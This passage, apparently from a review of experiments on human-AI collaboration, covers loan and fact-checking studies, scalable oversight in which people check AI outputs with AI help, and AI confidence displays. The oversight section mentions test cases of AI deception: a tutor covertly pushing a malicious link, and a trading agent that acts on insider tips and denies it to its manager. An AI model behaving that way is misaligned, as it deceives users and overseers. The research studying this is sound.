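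At the end, 69 specialists chose the full score for further cases, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal still preferred the full score. Specialists also differed in how they used the AI, and less experienced ones gained more from it. Using a statistical model of the specialists' past behaviour, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that tailoring the cutoff to each specialist, based on her past decisions, would add another 2.5 points.

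### Dividing cases between people and AI

In the loan experiment, a person decided every case, but a designer can also let the AI decide some cases and leave the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to find the best division of cases and tried it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, was right 73.3% of the time on its own.

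The AI showed its answer as a probability that the statement was true. Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted these probabilities to match the facts, so that about 70% of the statements marked 70% really were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability on every statement, and the researchers measured how accurate they were at each point on the scale. A few points on their estimated curve show the pattern:

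| Displayed probability | AI alone | People who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI on statements it was unsure about, which it rated between about 33% and 69% likely to be true, and less accurate on those it was confident about. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so people were right 73.5% of the time overall, almost exactly as often as the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI marked as certainly true than on those it marked 50%.

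This curve allowed the researchers to predict the results of designs they had not yet tested. If half the statements are marked 24% and the other half 81%, people are right about 76% of the time on average. If the AI merged the two groups, it would have to mark every statement about 53%, and people would be right only about 63% of the time. Merging lowers accuracy because the curve sags in the middle, so people are less accurate at the averaged probability than they are, on average, at the two original ones. With a curve of this shape, the AI should always show its full assessment of any statement it leaves to people. If confident assessments made people so careless that the curve bulged in the middle instead, hiding some of the information would be better.

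In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs. In the two designs with partial automation, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest. The accuracy figures cover all the statements, including those the AI decided:

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide, no AI | 68.9% |
| People decide, AI gives one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
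| People decide, AI shows its full assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, hides its assessment of the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, shows its assessment of the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |

None of the designs was less accurate than people working unaided. The best ones divided the statements between the AI and people, and were about 1.5 points more accurate than the AI alone. Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest made no detectable difference, since an assessment near 50% gives them little information. Partial automation cut the time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20, because they no longer had to look at every statement.

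Reducing the AI's assessment to three probabilities neither helped nor hurt the fact-checkers, whereas reducing the loan score to two messages raised accuracy by four points. One likely reason is that the loan specialists got a plain yes or no, while Agarwal and colleagues gave the fact-checkers numbers (24%, 57% or 81%) to avoid any effect of phrasing, and the middle number hardly favoured either answer. The fact-checkers could also search the web for information that the AI lacked, so a stronger push to follow the AI would have helped them less.

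People failed to follow the AI when it was confident, perhaps because they had too much faith in themselves or too little in the AI. In Kong and colleagues' model, both have the same effect on people's answers. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by asking people for probabilities as well as answers. They estimate that correcting the weight people gave their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. When people were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time.

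The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever the AI has done with the other statements. This is roughly right, since the predictions for all five designs were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted. Statements on which the AI was confident were probably also somewhat easier for people.

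In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate the results with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which alone is right on 86.4% of the statements. If people made every decision and saw the AI's assessment, their predicted accuracy is 83.0%. If people judged only the statements on which the AI was unsure, accuracy would be 86.7%, a gain over the AI alone that is too small to matter much in practice. The best design would still leave 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but people would add very little on most of them.

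These predictions are based on how people behaved in 2024. People who know that an AI is better may respond more strongly to the same displayed probability, which would reduce the 3.4 points by which they are predicted to lower its accuracy. Also, a difference of 0.3 points may not be real, because when Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

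### Whether a middle level is best

A middle level of assistance is neither best nor worst in general. The clearest peak in the middle comes from the fact-checking experiment, where accuracy rose when the AI took over the cases where it was confident and fell when it took over all cases. Both changes are too large to be chance, but the peak moves towards full automation as the AI improves.

At that peak, the AI did all the work on some statements and little or none on the others. Giving people the AI's assessment on every statement, a more usual kind of middle level, was 2.6 points less accurate. When people got the same kind of help on every case and the AI was clearly more accurate than they were, a verdict led to higher accuracy than more limited help. This was true for the loans, the hotel reviews and the better of the two news classifiers. Evidence without a verdict did best only with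 the other news classifier, which was less accurate than the participants, and its lead over the verdict could be due to chance. No experiment found a middle level that was clearly worse than both less help and more help.

Chess gives another reason to prefer less help, even from an excellent AI, because one decision can lead to others that the person must make alone. Most of the other experiments used separate cases, so being unprepared for the next one did little harm. They also didn't test an AI that worked well for a long time and then failed, the situation in which the control-room research found the main harm from automation. If the same is true of AI advice, a level of help that performs best in a short experiment could be the wrong choice for work in which a rare failure has serious consequences.

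## Experiments on people checking AI outputs with AI help

AI developers use people's judgements of their systems' outputs to train new models and to catch harmful behaviour. If the judges can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training will reward answers that look correct. As outputs have become longer and more technical, researchers have started giving the judges AI help, an approach known as scalable or amplified oversight.

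The problem of overlapping evidence can also arise between the assistant and the system it helps to check, because both may have the same blind spots. Suppose that 10% of the system's outputs are flawed and that the assistant misjudges 10% of outputs. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the assistant misses a flaw in 1% of all outputs. If the assistant's errors all fall on the flawed outputs, it misses every flaw, even though it still judges 90% of outputs correctly.

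### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time.

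The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on these difficult sentences, with a separate group of about 70 people for each kind and another group without help. Five of the ten results show the pattern:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
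| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Only the group shown search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the group without help. When the AI's verdict (which they didn't see) was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for the group without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for the group without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

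People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, well below the 61.5% for people without help. Displaying the AI's confidence did not prevent this, nor did the accuracy bonus or the on-screen warnings. Showing people the two opposing arguments avoided the harm but gave no benefit. The arguments were about twice as long as any other kind of help, so people may have ignored them.

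Jain and colleagues also let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the other 280. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when those people had no help and 91.3% when they had the quotations, both higher than the AI alone. Both figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. Some of the two-point difference may come from practice, because the group with quotations included people from earlier rounds. In a later round, overall accuracy was 90.3% with practised people who had no help.

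In that later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and Jain and colleagues found that people were less accurate with the fullest display than without help. This fits the break-even formula, in which more skilled people need a better AI to benefit.

### Two candidate answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a fuller form of help on a wider range of questions, covering science, logic, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. The AI, GPT-5-mini, gave its two most likely answers and briefly explained each. The researchers tested this only on questions where the AI was least confident, since a developer would most want people to judge those.

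On the 122 questions analyzed, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI got right. It also rose from 19.3% to 24.6% on questions the AI got wrong, but this increase was not significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, but their accuracy on those questions did not fall. The gain was statistically significant in one group of questions and not in the other, but that doesn't show that the gains differ. The difference between the gains, estimated from the published intervals, is about 12 points, with a rough interval from −2 to 26.

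It is also unclear how often the suggestions were wrong. The researchers counted the AI as wrong if its most common answer over 20 runs was wrong, but people saw two answers. When the AI was counted as wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were still right 22% of the time, so one of the two suggestions must sometimes have been correct.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the answers into a final one. This worked well for questions that required looking up several facts, but overall accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below the baseline.

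It failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The AI split the task into ten questions about gardening and left out the one people were supposed to answer, which was whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Help that spreads the AI's errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) adapted both methods for a much larger study. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People decided, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Almost a third of the items were questions about cultural facts, which have less to do with checking an AI's behaviour. Three people judged each item with each kind of help, and three judged it without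 any. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

In the candidate-answer method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced up to three possible answers with a short argument for each. People saw them in random order and without the AI's confidence, so they couldn't just pick the one it ranked highest.

In the subtask method, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and answered each one several times. If its answers to a question mostly agreed, it filled in that answer. Otherwise, it left the question blank. People could edit the filled-in answers and had to complete the blanks. The AI then either split the unresolved parts further or wrote a final response for the person to review. This was meant to direct people's effort to questions the AI couldn't answer reliably, but the AI often left no blanks. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks.

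People's overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. These small differences are the net result of larger gains and losses. On items Sonnet got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers. On items Gemini got wrong by itself, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On items the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and by 11.5 points with subtasks.

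People therefore became a worse check on the AI, though their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Without help, they and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. With candidate answers, they were both wrong on nearly 28%. Always choosing the correct answer when either Sonnet or the person had it would give 78% accuracy with unaided people but only about 72% with assisted ones.

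Nobody can yet choose that well. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The lost corrections would matter more to a developer who investigates every disagreement between people and the model, because assisted people would raise fewer justified alarms.

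The robot instructions show why the kind of error matters as well as the number. People correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Both kinds of help improved their accuracy on safe plans, but an overseer who cares mostly about preventing accidents would be worse off with either.

People often missed the AI's mistakes even when they were shown alternatives. When Sonnet's highest-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of people who chose a listed candidate picked the right one on the deception task, and 16% did so when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50%. People could not see the ranking, so either the arguments for the wrong answers must have persuaded them or they were already inclined to make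 the same mistakes.

In one deception case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. The dataset labels the report not deceptive because it disclosed the role of the tips, and all three people without help agreed. Sonnet offered arguments for both answers, and all three people who saw them called the report deceptive, though with less confidence on average than the unaided group. They seem to have accepted the AI's preferred answer despite doubting it.

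### Break-even points in the data

The break-even formula shows how these gains and losses add up. With candidate answers, people gained 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and lost 16.1 where it was wrong. The break-even point is 16.1 / (7.3 + 16.1), or about 69%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so its help should have lowered accuracy slightly:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. With subtasks, accuracy rose by 11.5 points when Gemini was right and fell by 14.4 points when it was wrong, so Gemini had to be right more than about 56% of the time for overall accuracy to improve. It was right about 63% of the time, and overall accuracy rose by two points.

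This agreement follows from arithmetic, since overall accuracy is an average over the items the model got right and those it got wrong, so it does not show whether people would react the same way to a better model. But the two methods had very different break-even points on the same tasks, which adds to the doubts about Wickens and Dixon's 70% threshold.

The same calculation works for the other two experiments. Here the quotations and the full display come from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking, and the two candidate answers from Xu and colleagues:

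| Help | Change where AI right | Change where AI wrong | Break-even | AI's accuracy | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 | none | 60.5% | +6.0 |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | about +15 | about −16 | about 52% | 60.5% | +2.5 |
| Two candidate answers | +17.4 | +5.3 | none | 37.7% | +9.9 |
| Up to three candidate answers | +7.3 | −16.1 | 69% | 65.3% | −0.8 |
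| Subtasks, Gemini | +11.5 | −14.4 | 56% | 63% | +2.0 |

"None" means accuracy did not fall in either kind of case, so the formula gives no minimum for the AI's accuracy. Both "None" entries depend on small gains that could be due to chance, and a small loss is also possible.

### How far to trust the large study

Shi and colleagues stress that their comparisons are observational. They ran the groups in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap in results. Sonnet supplied all the candidate answers and Gemini all the subtasks, so the comparisons also can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

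For the table's right and wrong columns, Shi and colleagues sorted items by the answer each model gave when working alone, not by the advice people saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when working alone, but not when helping people. An item could therefore count as one the AI got right even though the AI's advice was wrong.

This difference seems to explain much of candidate answers' poor result. On 300 factual questions that normally require a web search, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Without those questions, they would have raised overall accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it by 0.8. The study therefore gives little reason to think that candidate answers from an assistant with web access would lower overall accuracy. The study is better evidence that people's errors move towards the AI's, because accuracy also fell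 on the unsafe robot plans, where web search should hardly matter.

The researchers found and corrected two data-handling errors that had distorted the comparisons. First, some questions had about seven unaided answers but only three assisted ones. Because larger groups vote more accurately, this imbalance alone had reversed the apparent effect of the help. Second, on the cultural questions, the software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions.

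### Why candidate answers helped in one study and not the other

Candidate answers raised accuracy by almost ten points in Xu and colleagues' experiment and lowered it slightly in Shi and colleagues' study. Web access is one likely reason for the difference, since GPT-5-mini could search the web when it wrote its suggestions and people could go online to check them.

The choice of questions probably matters as much. Xu and colleagues used only questions on which the AI was unsure. On the ones it got wrong, people without help were right only 19.3% of the time, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could change. The corresponding figure was 36.7% in the larger study, which also included mistakes the AI made confidently. An AI that is unsure between two answers is also more likely to include the right one among its suggestions than an AI that is confidently wrong.

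The use of group answers in the larger study does not explain the difference. When Shi and colleagues looked at individuals and gave each dataset equal weight, candidate answers still lowered accuracy by 12.6 points where Sonnet was wrong. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the smaller experiment's interval rules out a loss of more than about two points.

The unaided baselines may differ too. Xu and colleagues allowed people in every group to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Shi and colleagues don't know how many of their participants searched the web.

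### Believing that the AI is usually right

People who check an AI's work usually have some idea of how reliable the AI is before they start. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few people would know the answers. Each question had two options.

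In the first experiment, 192 people guessed the answers to four questions and then discussed them with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still below the AI's 75%. On average, the probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved about half as far towards its wrong answers as towards its right ones (measured in log-odds), so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

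Half of these people had first read the AI's arguments for both options. Reading these arguments did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced this second finding.

People corrected the AI in 72 conversations. In 40 of them, they caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a model that is consistently wrong.

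The other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up. Experts had judged that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one suggestion on the list was likely to point towards the right answer. Even so, people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while the AI was again right 75% of the time.

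These scores don't by themselves show bias, since people who couldn't tell when the AI was wrong would have done best to follow it every time. A better sign of confirmation bias is that people became more confident in the AI's answers after their research even when those answers were wrong, but this may also have happened because non-experts misunderstood what they found. Recchia and colleagues told everyone the same thing about the AI, so they could not measure how much people's expectations of it mattered. To measure that, they would have had to give different groups different expectations about the same advice.

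Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest, much like the cutoff rule in Almog's model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove this explanation. If they are right, the advantage came from human knowledge that the chatbot lacked, and it will shrink as models' knowledge grows.

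## Experiments on trust and displayed confidence

To study how people's expectations of an AI affect their decisions, some researchers have asked people how much they trust it and then recorded whether they follow its advice. Others have changed the confidence the AI displays with each answer.

### Very low and very high trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems in a row. On each problem, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem, when the participant's first answer to that problem differed from the AI's.

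Srinivasan and Thomason had two groups of 30 lay people answer school science questions, one with an AI that was right 71% of the time and the other with an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time. Twenty doctors diagnosed simulated patients with the more accurate AI. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Lay people showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that people made worse decisions when their trust was very high or very low than when it was moderate.

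The evidence against low trust is stronger than the evidence against high trust. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI's errors were random, so in about 18% of cases the AI should have been right and the doctor wrong, and in about 21% the reverse. At the rates above, the AI's advice would raise doctors' accuracy at every level of trust, to about 78% with low trust, 83% with moderate trust and 80% with high trust. The figure for high trust is probably too low, because the 40% rejection rate combines moderate and high trust. If highly trusting doctors accepted about 81% of the AI's correct diagnoses instead of 60%, they would do as well as moderately trusting doctors.

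It is unclear whether trust caused the behaviour. The ratings came first, so the behaviour can't have caused them. But nobody assigned trust at random, so another factor could explain both. For example, a doctor who doubts her own judgment may rate the AI highly and follow it often. *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that people may also follow wrong advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility, neither of which requires trust.

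The strong correlations between trust and switching to the AI's answer (0.80 to 0.95) are based on average behaviour at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between people and problems. They therefore don't contradict the weak link among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists. A better test would give some people a lucky run of advice and others an unlucky one, then compare how they respond to the same next recommendation. Luck does seem to affect trust, since the AI's accuracy over the last five problems correlated at about 0.35 with people's trust ratings.

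### Overconfident and underconfident AI

People can also judge each piece of advice by the confidence the AI displays with it. An AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people are right about 65% of the time on these photos. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the confidence it displayed averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People answered before seeing the AI's answer and never learned whether they were right. In a second experiment, the researchers warned another 126 people if the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos.

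| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Recognised the AI's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | No | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | No | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points | 76% |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points | – |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points | 74% |

Without a warning, people accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. Either bias lowered their accuracy by about five points compared with calibrated confidence, though all groups still gained from the AI's help.

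People could hardly have noticed the bias by themselves. If a person's errors and the AI's are independent, the overconfident AI should agree with the person on about 5.1 of the ten practice photos, compared with about 5.6 if its 80% confidence were accurate. Even with feedback, ten photos are too few to distinguish an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80%. The people who recognised the bias in the second experiment were probably repeating what the researchers had told them.

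The warning about overconfidence led people to reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, so accuracy barely changed. People also trusted the AI's answers less, though the answers were as accurate as before. One reason may be that the warning gave the example of an AI that displays 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice as large as the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too much.

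In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI labelled each answer as high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one) and misleading on seven (low for a right answer or high for a wrong one). People's accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

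In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, people whose first answer was wrong corrected it after right advice about 65% of the time when the AI's confidence was high and 14% when it was low. People whose first answer was right abandoned it after wrong advice about 32% of the time when confidence was high and 12% when it was low. These percentages are converted from the odds of error that the study reports. Low confidence therefore protected some right answers but prevented many more corrections.

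Fregosi and colleagues did not ask people whether they had noticed the misleading labels. People rated the AI slightly more useful when its label was helpful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale), which the researchers interpret as a sign that people sensed the difference. But everyone saw the same advice and label on a given puzzle, so differences between puzzles could partly explain both this result and the gap in accuracy.

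Even calibrated confidence may mislead people if they don't take the numbers at face value. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of choice, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used values for Americans under which a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. In one experiment, people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts did not by itself make decisions follow them more closely, but exaggerating the calibrated probabilities to offset the expected distortion did. The exaggeration also worked in a second experiment, on loans. People reported about the same level of trust in every version.

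Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions followed the forecasts, so their results don't show that the decisions were better. But Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that exaggerating an AI's confidence can make people more accurate. This is plausible if people otherwise give the AI too little weight, and is similar to how undertrust can offset double-counting. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an overconfident AI did not make people more accurate.

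### Flagging the AI's own errors

A person can be poor at telling right advice from wrong even if her average trust in the AI exactly matches its average accuracy.

Suppose two AIs are each right on 70 of 100 cases. The first displays 70% confidence every time. The second displays 90% confidence on 60 cases, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% confidence on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A person who is right 65% of the time on either kind of case does best with the first AI by always following it, which gives her 70 right answers. With the second, she can follow the confident answers and use her own judgment on the rest, which gives her 54 + 26 = 80 right answers.

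The second AI has more metacognitive sensitivity, meaning its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose an AI gives three right answers with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers with confidence of 70% and 50%. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for spotting errors, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

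Subtracting 20 points from every confidence score in this example would leave the AUC at 0.83, because the answers would stay in the same order. Developers can often correct calibration after training with this kind of adjustment, but they usually have to change the model or its training to improve sensitivity.

*Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the model of AI confidence described earlier, also tested it on 110 people. They watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and decided which of four colours was the most common. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own answer. After that, they learned the correct colour. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

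The model predicts how accurate an ideal user would be. Let c be her chance of being right on her own, which is the same in every case, and θ the AI's accuracy. Let d be the distance between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in log-odds and divided by the standard deviation. The AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier. Her accuracy with the AI is:

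c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where

r = (logit(c) − logit(θ)) / d − d/2

and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). She follows the AI when its confidence is above the point where it becomes more accurate than she is. Φ(r) is the share of its right answers that fall below that point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first part of the formula counts the cases where she keeps her own answer and is right, and the second part counts the right answers she accepts from the AI.

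| AI accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Four of the AIs were equally accurate, but people's accuracy with them ranged from 67% to 78%. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than the three that were right 66% of the time but were worse at flagging their errors. An ideal user of the more accurate AI with an AUC of 0.99 would reject about 93% of its wrong answers and only 4% of its right ones. People came close to the ideal scores. They could in principle beat them, because the formula assumes that a person is equally sure of every answer.

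Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the trend across them is clear. The trend probably depends on the feedback people received after every trial. Developers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. On a reading test with 102 versions of various language models, accuracy and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate models were usually also better at flagging their errors.

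### Learning to correct the AI's confidence

If people can learn what an AI's confidence means, the AI's calibration matters less. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), by the same researchers as *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 200 people. People again saw moving dots, followed by an AI's answer and confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. All the colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 trials, people learned whether they had judged correctly.

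The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was roughly accurate for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. For a fourth group, it was reversed, so answers given with low confidence were more likely to be right. In all four groups, someone who knew the pattern could have correctly judged 97% of the AI's answers as right or wrong.

| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
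|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People in the first three groups learned equally well, so a consistent bias in the AI's confidence did little lasting harm. The reversed group's 69% average combines people who learned the pattern with people who did not. In the last 20 trials, about 44% of that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

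Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person translates the AI's confidence c into her own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is her baseline trust, and w is how strongly she responds to the AI's confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, she takes the confidence at face value. A negative w means that she reads it in reverse. After each trial, she compares her estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

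new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α′ × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and α′ control the size of the adjustments. They can differ after right and wrong answers, and from person to person.

Suppose that b is 0.6 and w is 0.7, close to where people started, and the AI displays 80% confidence. The person then estimates that the AI has about an 83% chance of being right. If the AI is wrong, her error is −0.83. With the overconfident group's average learning rates after wrong answers (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to about 0.22 and w to 0.64. The next time the AI displays 80% confidence, she will estimate its chance of being right at about 75%.

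By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group, so people treated a displayed 50% as a 13% chance of being right. In the reversed group, w reached −2.15 among the people who learned the pattern. Among those who didn't, w was close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to use it in reverse. The model matched 75% of people's judgments, so it doesn't fully account for how they made them.

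Li and Steyvers did not test learning without feedback. In their model, a person who never finds out whether the AI was right has no error to learn from. She could compare the AI's answers with her own, but she would count its correct answers as errors whenever she was wrong. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' first experiment, in which only about a quarter of people recognised a biased AI without feedback. That experiment had only ten practice photos and a much smaller bias, so it does not show that people could never learn this way.

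### Explanations timed to trust

In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason changed the AI's behaviour when a person's trust was very low or very high. If the person's last trust rating was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. If it was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation, for example that the patient probably had laryngitis but pain around the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. Other participants saw explanations on every problem or on none.

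When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. They also reduced the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance by 19% to 36%, so they did not just replace over-reliance with under-reliance. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this sum by 9% to 38%. Accuracy on these problems improved by 8% to 20% with counter-explanations and by 10% to 19% with supporting ones.

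Showing explanations on every problem worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations made highly trusting lay people less accurate when they used the overconfident AI.

The method also worked with a real chatbot, the small Llama-3.1-8B. On problems where trust was very low or very high and the person disagreed with the chatbot, accuracy was 67.8% with timed explanations and 58.4% without them. With the explanations, people rejected right advice 44% of the time when trust was low, down from 65%, and accepted wrong advice 42% of the time when trust was high, down from 56%.

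These figures exclude problems on which trust was moderate or the person agreed with the AI, so the improvement over a whole session would be smaller. The comparison is also flawed because the explanations could change people's later trust, so the people who still had low trust halfway through a session may have differed between the groups. People shown supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and the extra time may explain part of the benefit. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause after the advice was enough to reduce over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

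The main practical drawback is that people must keep rating their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's record and the person's answers, but none of their methods reliably detected very low or very high trust.

### Paying people to think

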